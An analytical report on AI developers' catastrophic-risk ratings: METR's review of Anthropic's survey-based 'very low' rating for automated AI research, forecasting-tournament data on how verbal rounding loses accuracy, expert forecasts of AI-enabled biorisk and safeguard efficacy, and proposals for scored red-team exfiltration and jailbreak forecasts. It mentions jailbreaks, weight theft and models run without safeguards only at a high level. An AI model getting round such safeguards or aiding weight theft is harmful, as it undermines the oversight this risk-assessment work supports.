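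The range narrowed considerably in a second survey, after respondents had seen one another's forecasts and the result of a relevant experiment. It isn't clear how much of the narrowing came from learning and how much from moving towards the group. The same doubt applies to RAND's scores and to the Delphi study of 272 experts.

### METR's review of a "very low" rating

The most detailed outside check on an AI developer's risk rating concerns automated research rather than misuse or theft. Anthropic's February 2026 report also rated as "very low" the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR published a review that agreed with the rating but found the evidence for it inadequate.

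METR could say both because, for each major claim in the section, its reviewers separately recorded whether the reasoning supported the claim, whether Anthropic had explained the evidence clearly, and whether they believed the claim themselves.

Anthropic's main evidence was an internal survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would both have chosen it. Even if all 16 had chosen it from the start, the survey could not have distinguished a very low risk from a substantial one.

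Five of the sixteen employees initially put the chance at 50% or higher. Going by those first answers, two employees picked at random would have agreed on whether the chance was below 50% only about 54% of the time, which is not much better than the vulnerability scorers. Anthropic then contacted the five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question again, so fifteen had said no and one had not given a revised answer.

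Anthropic followed up on surprising answers, which is reasonable, but only on those that implied a higher risk. If two people misread the question in opposite directions, this procedure corrects only the one whose answer implied more risk. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But it thought the wording might have nudged people, because the survey opened with a statement that it was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher safety level in or out, and the key table asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted, based on its own trials with programmers, that people can judge well how much AI affects their work.

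METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low if Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research. METR objected that a model could speed up AI development enough to be dangerous by running every experiment and analysing every result, even if people still chose the direction of the research.

METR accepted the verdict because of evidence from outside the report. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and months of public use had produced no credible reports that the model had automated any field relevant to the risk.

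This does not vindicate Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic had to make its judgement in February without those months of experience, and its survey might have produced the same "very low" for a model with a 40% chance of replacing a researcher. If a verdict turns out right for reasons the assessor didn't have, that gives little reason to trust the assessor's next verdict. But a poor argument doesn't show that the verdict is false, as METR's own conclusion illustrates. Readers of any written assessment should therefore judge its conclusion and its reasoning separately.

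METR's practice of scoring the two separately could be applied unchanged to the weapons sections, which end in the same kind of verdict. Its suggested fix for the survey, adding an answer such as "less than 1%" or letting people write any percentage, could also be applied there. The agreement between METR's and Anthropic's ratings is weaker evidence because METR knew Anthropic's answer before it started and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. METR wants future agreements to let the developer redact the review but not veto its publication.

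### What rounding does to accuracy

One year without a catastrophe is too little evidence to tell whether a "very low" rating was accurate. Suppose one assessor puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% per year and another at 5%. Both expect any given year to pass without one, and it would take about 56 such years in a row for the evidence to favour the first assessor by ten to one. Researchers who want to measure accuracy therefore use many questions whose answers will be known sooner.

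Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions covered events such as elections and nuclear tests. Forecasters gave percentages, and the researchers measured their errors with the Brier score, on which lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the squared gap between the forecast and the result. A forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

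The researchers then rounded every forecast to the middle of a band, as though the forecaster had used a word instead of a number, and recalculated the errors. Three bands correspond to "low", "moderate" and "high". Two bands correspond to phrases such as "we assess", which mean only that the writer thinks something is more likely than not.

| Forecasters | Average rise in error: seven bands (US directive) | Three bands | Two bands |
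|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |
| Everyone | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |

On average, rounding made even the untrained forecasters less accurate. It might have helped, since people tend to be overconfident and rounding can move their extreme estimates towards the middle. The very large percentage increases in error for superforecasters partly reflect how small their errors were to begin with, but they also show that coarse verbal categories lose the most information when forecasters are most accurate.

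Rounding a forecast to the middle of a wide band can make it much less accurate. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 2% has an expected Brier score of 0.0196. A three-band scale changes the forecast to 16.7%, the middle of the lowest band, and the expected score more than doubles to 0.041. The seven-band American scale changes it to 3%, and the score hardly changes.

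For AI catastrophes, seven bands are a worse substitute for numbers than their similar Brier scores suggest. The Brier score gives little weight to small absolute differences, but for rare disasters the ratio matters. If the true chance is 0.3% and the band turns it into 3%, the expected Brier score rises by only 0.0007, but the expected deaths from an event that would kill a million people rise from 3,000 to 30,000. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum similarly reports Friedman's remark that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

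The tournament differs from AI risk rating in other ways. Its questions had clear answers, and forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed, never about an event many years away. They also gave numbers rather than words, and the researchers did the rounding. The result shows that rounding destroys information when the forecaster has some, but it is unknown whether anyone can tell a 0.5% chance of weight theft from a 2% chance.

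That uncertainty is a poor reason to record only a rounded rating. A developer loses nothing by privately recording a number next to each verbal rating it publishes. It can ignore the numbers if they turn out to be noise, but nobody can test whether they are noise unless it records them.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has done the most directly relevant work on misuse. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. They asked for the yearly risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how that risk would change if AI models reached certain abilities and if governments and developers introduced controls.

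| Assumption | Median expert's estimate per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with controls | 0.4% |

The controls were safeguards against jailbreaks and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. On these figures, they remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, or about 89%. There are few other published numerical estimates of how well controls work against misuse. But this one is a judgement about controls that the experts were told to assume, and an assumed control may not be running in practice. Anthropic's feedback platforms, for example, went eleven months without classifiers.

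The estimate also depends on weight security. The AI safeguards in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* included a requirement that the most advanced models stay proprietary, with closed weights. If there were a 10% chance that someone stole the weights and escaped the safeguards, and the risk then returned to 1.25%, the overall figure would be about 0.49% instead of 0.4%. The true increase would be smaller, because DNA companies would still screen their orders.

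Most of the experts thought AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. An assessor who had relied on the experts would have expected this capability more than five years later than it arrived.

The condition attached to the 1.5% figure had now been met, so the experts' answers, taken literally, implied a risk of 1.5%. Yet in Parry and colleagues' later survey, the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%. The respondents and the definition of the outbreak differed slightly, so this doesn't prove inconsistency, but it does suggest that people give higher risk estimates when they imagine a future test result than when the result arrives. Capability thresholds depend on the same kind of advance judgement,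 and developers that revise a threshold after a model crosses it may be doing what these forecasters did.

### A prediction that went wrong in the other direction

Parry and colleagues checked forecasts against the results of an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from the summer of 2025, several of them without their biological safeguards. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

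| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, but AI made no detectable difference. The people who knew most about the laboratory work made the least accurate forecasts. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small and the differences between them noisy, so the result is a good reason for a developer to ask both virologists and superforecasters, but it doesn't establish that superforecasters should replace virologists.

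The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect. The percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, so the true rate with AI could be as high as about 13%, though certainly not 40%. The experiment used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger ones released since.

The experts underestimated how soon AI would pass a demanding test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the laboratory, so no single correction, such as doubling every estimate, would have fixed both errors. They went wrong in inferring practical help from test scores, an inference that every misuse rating has to make. Anthropic's planning trial measured only written plans, so an assessor who treated its results as evidence of laboratory skill would have made the same mistake as the virologists.

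Respondents' estimates changed only slightly after they learned the result. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They still expected AI to become more useful, predicting a success rate of 7% if someone repeated the experiment in 2026 and 11% in 2030. When asked to imagine that AI had increased the success rate from 5% to 25%, they put the outbreak risk at 0.7%.

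Those forecasts of future success may well be too low. Parry and colleagues note that AI models' scores on standard tests have exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations, and the institute concluded from its 2026 surveys of experts on the future of AI research that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But although experts have underestimated test scores before, they overestimated results in laboratory work. An assessor should expect a misuse rating to go out of date sooner than the experts predict, without assuming that the danger has grown as fast as the scores.

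### Making ratings checkable

These findings about biology apply fairly directly to misuse ratings, because the same kind of expert makes the judgements behind them. They apply to weight theft only by analogy, because nobody seems to have scored forecasts about theft, and the errors virologists make in judging novices are no guide to how well security experts judge spies.

Some theft ratings could still be tested. Before a developer hires a team to try to copy a harmless file out of its protected systems, several assessors could each write down the chance that the team will succeed and the chance that staff will notice. After twenty such exercises at different developers, Brier scores would show which assessors had forecast most accurately. Comparing their written answers before anyone discusses them would also provide the missing test of agreement. For misuse, assessors could predict how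 many universal jailbreaks the next bug bounty will find or how long the repairs will take. Anthropic has already forecast how often jailbreaks would be publicly known, and anyone with the dates when they were known could score that forecast.
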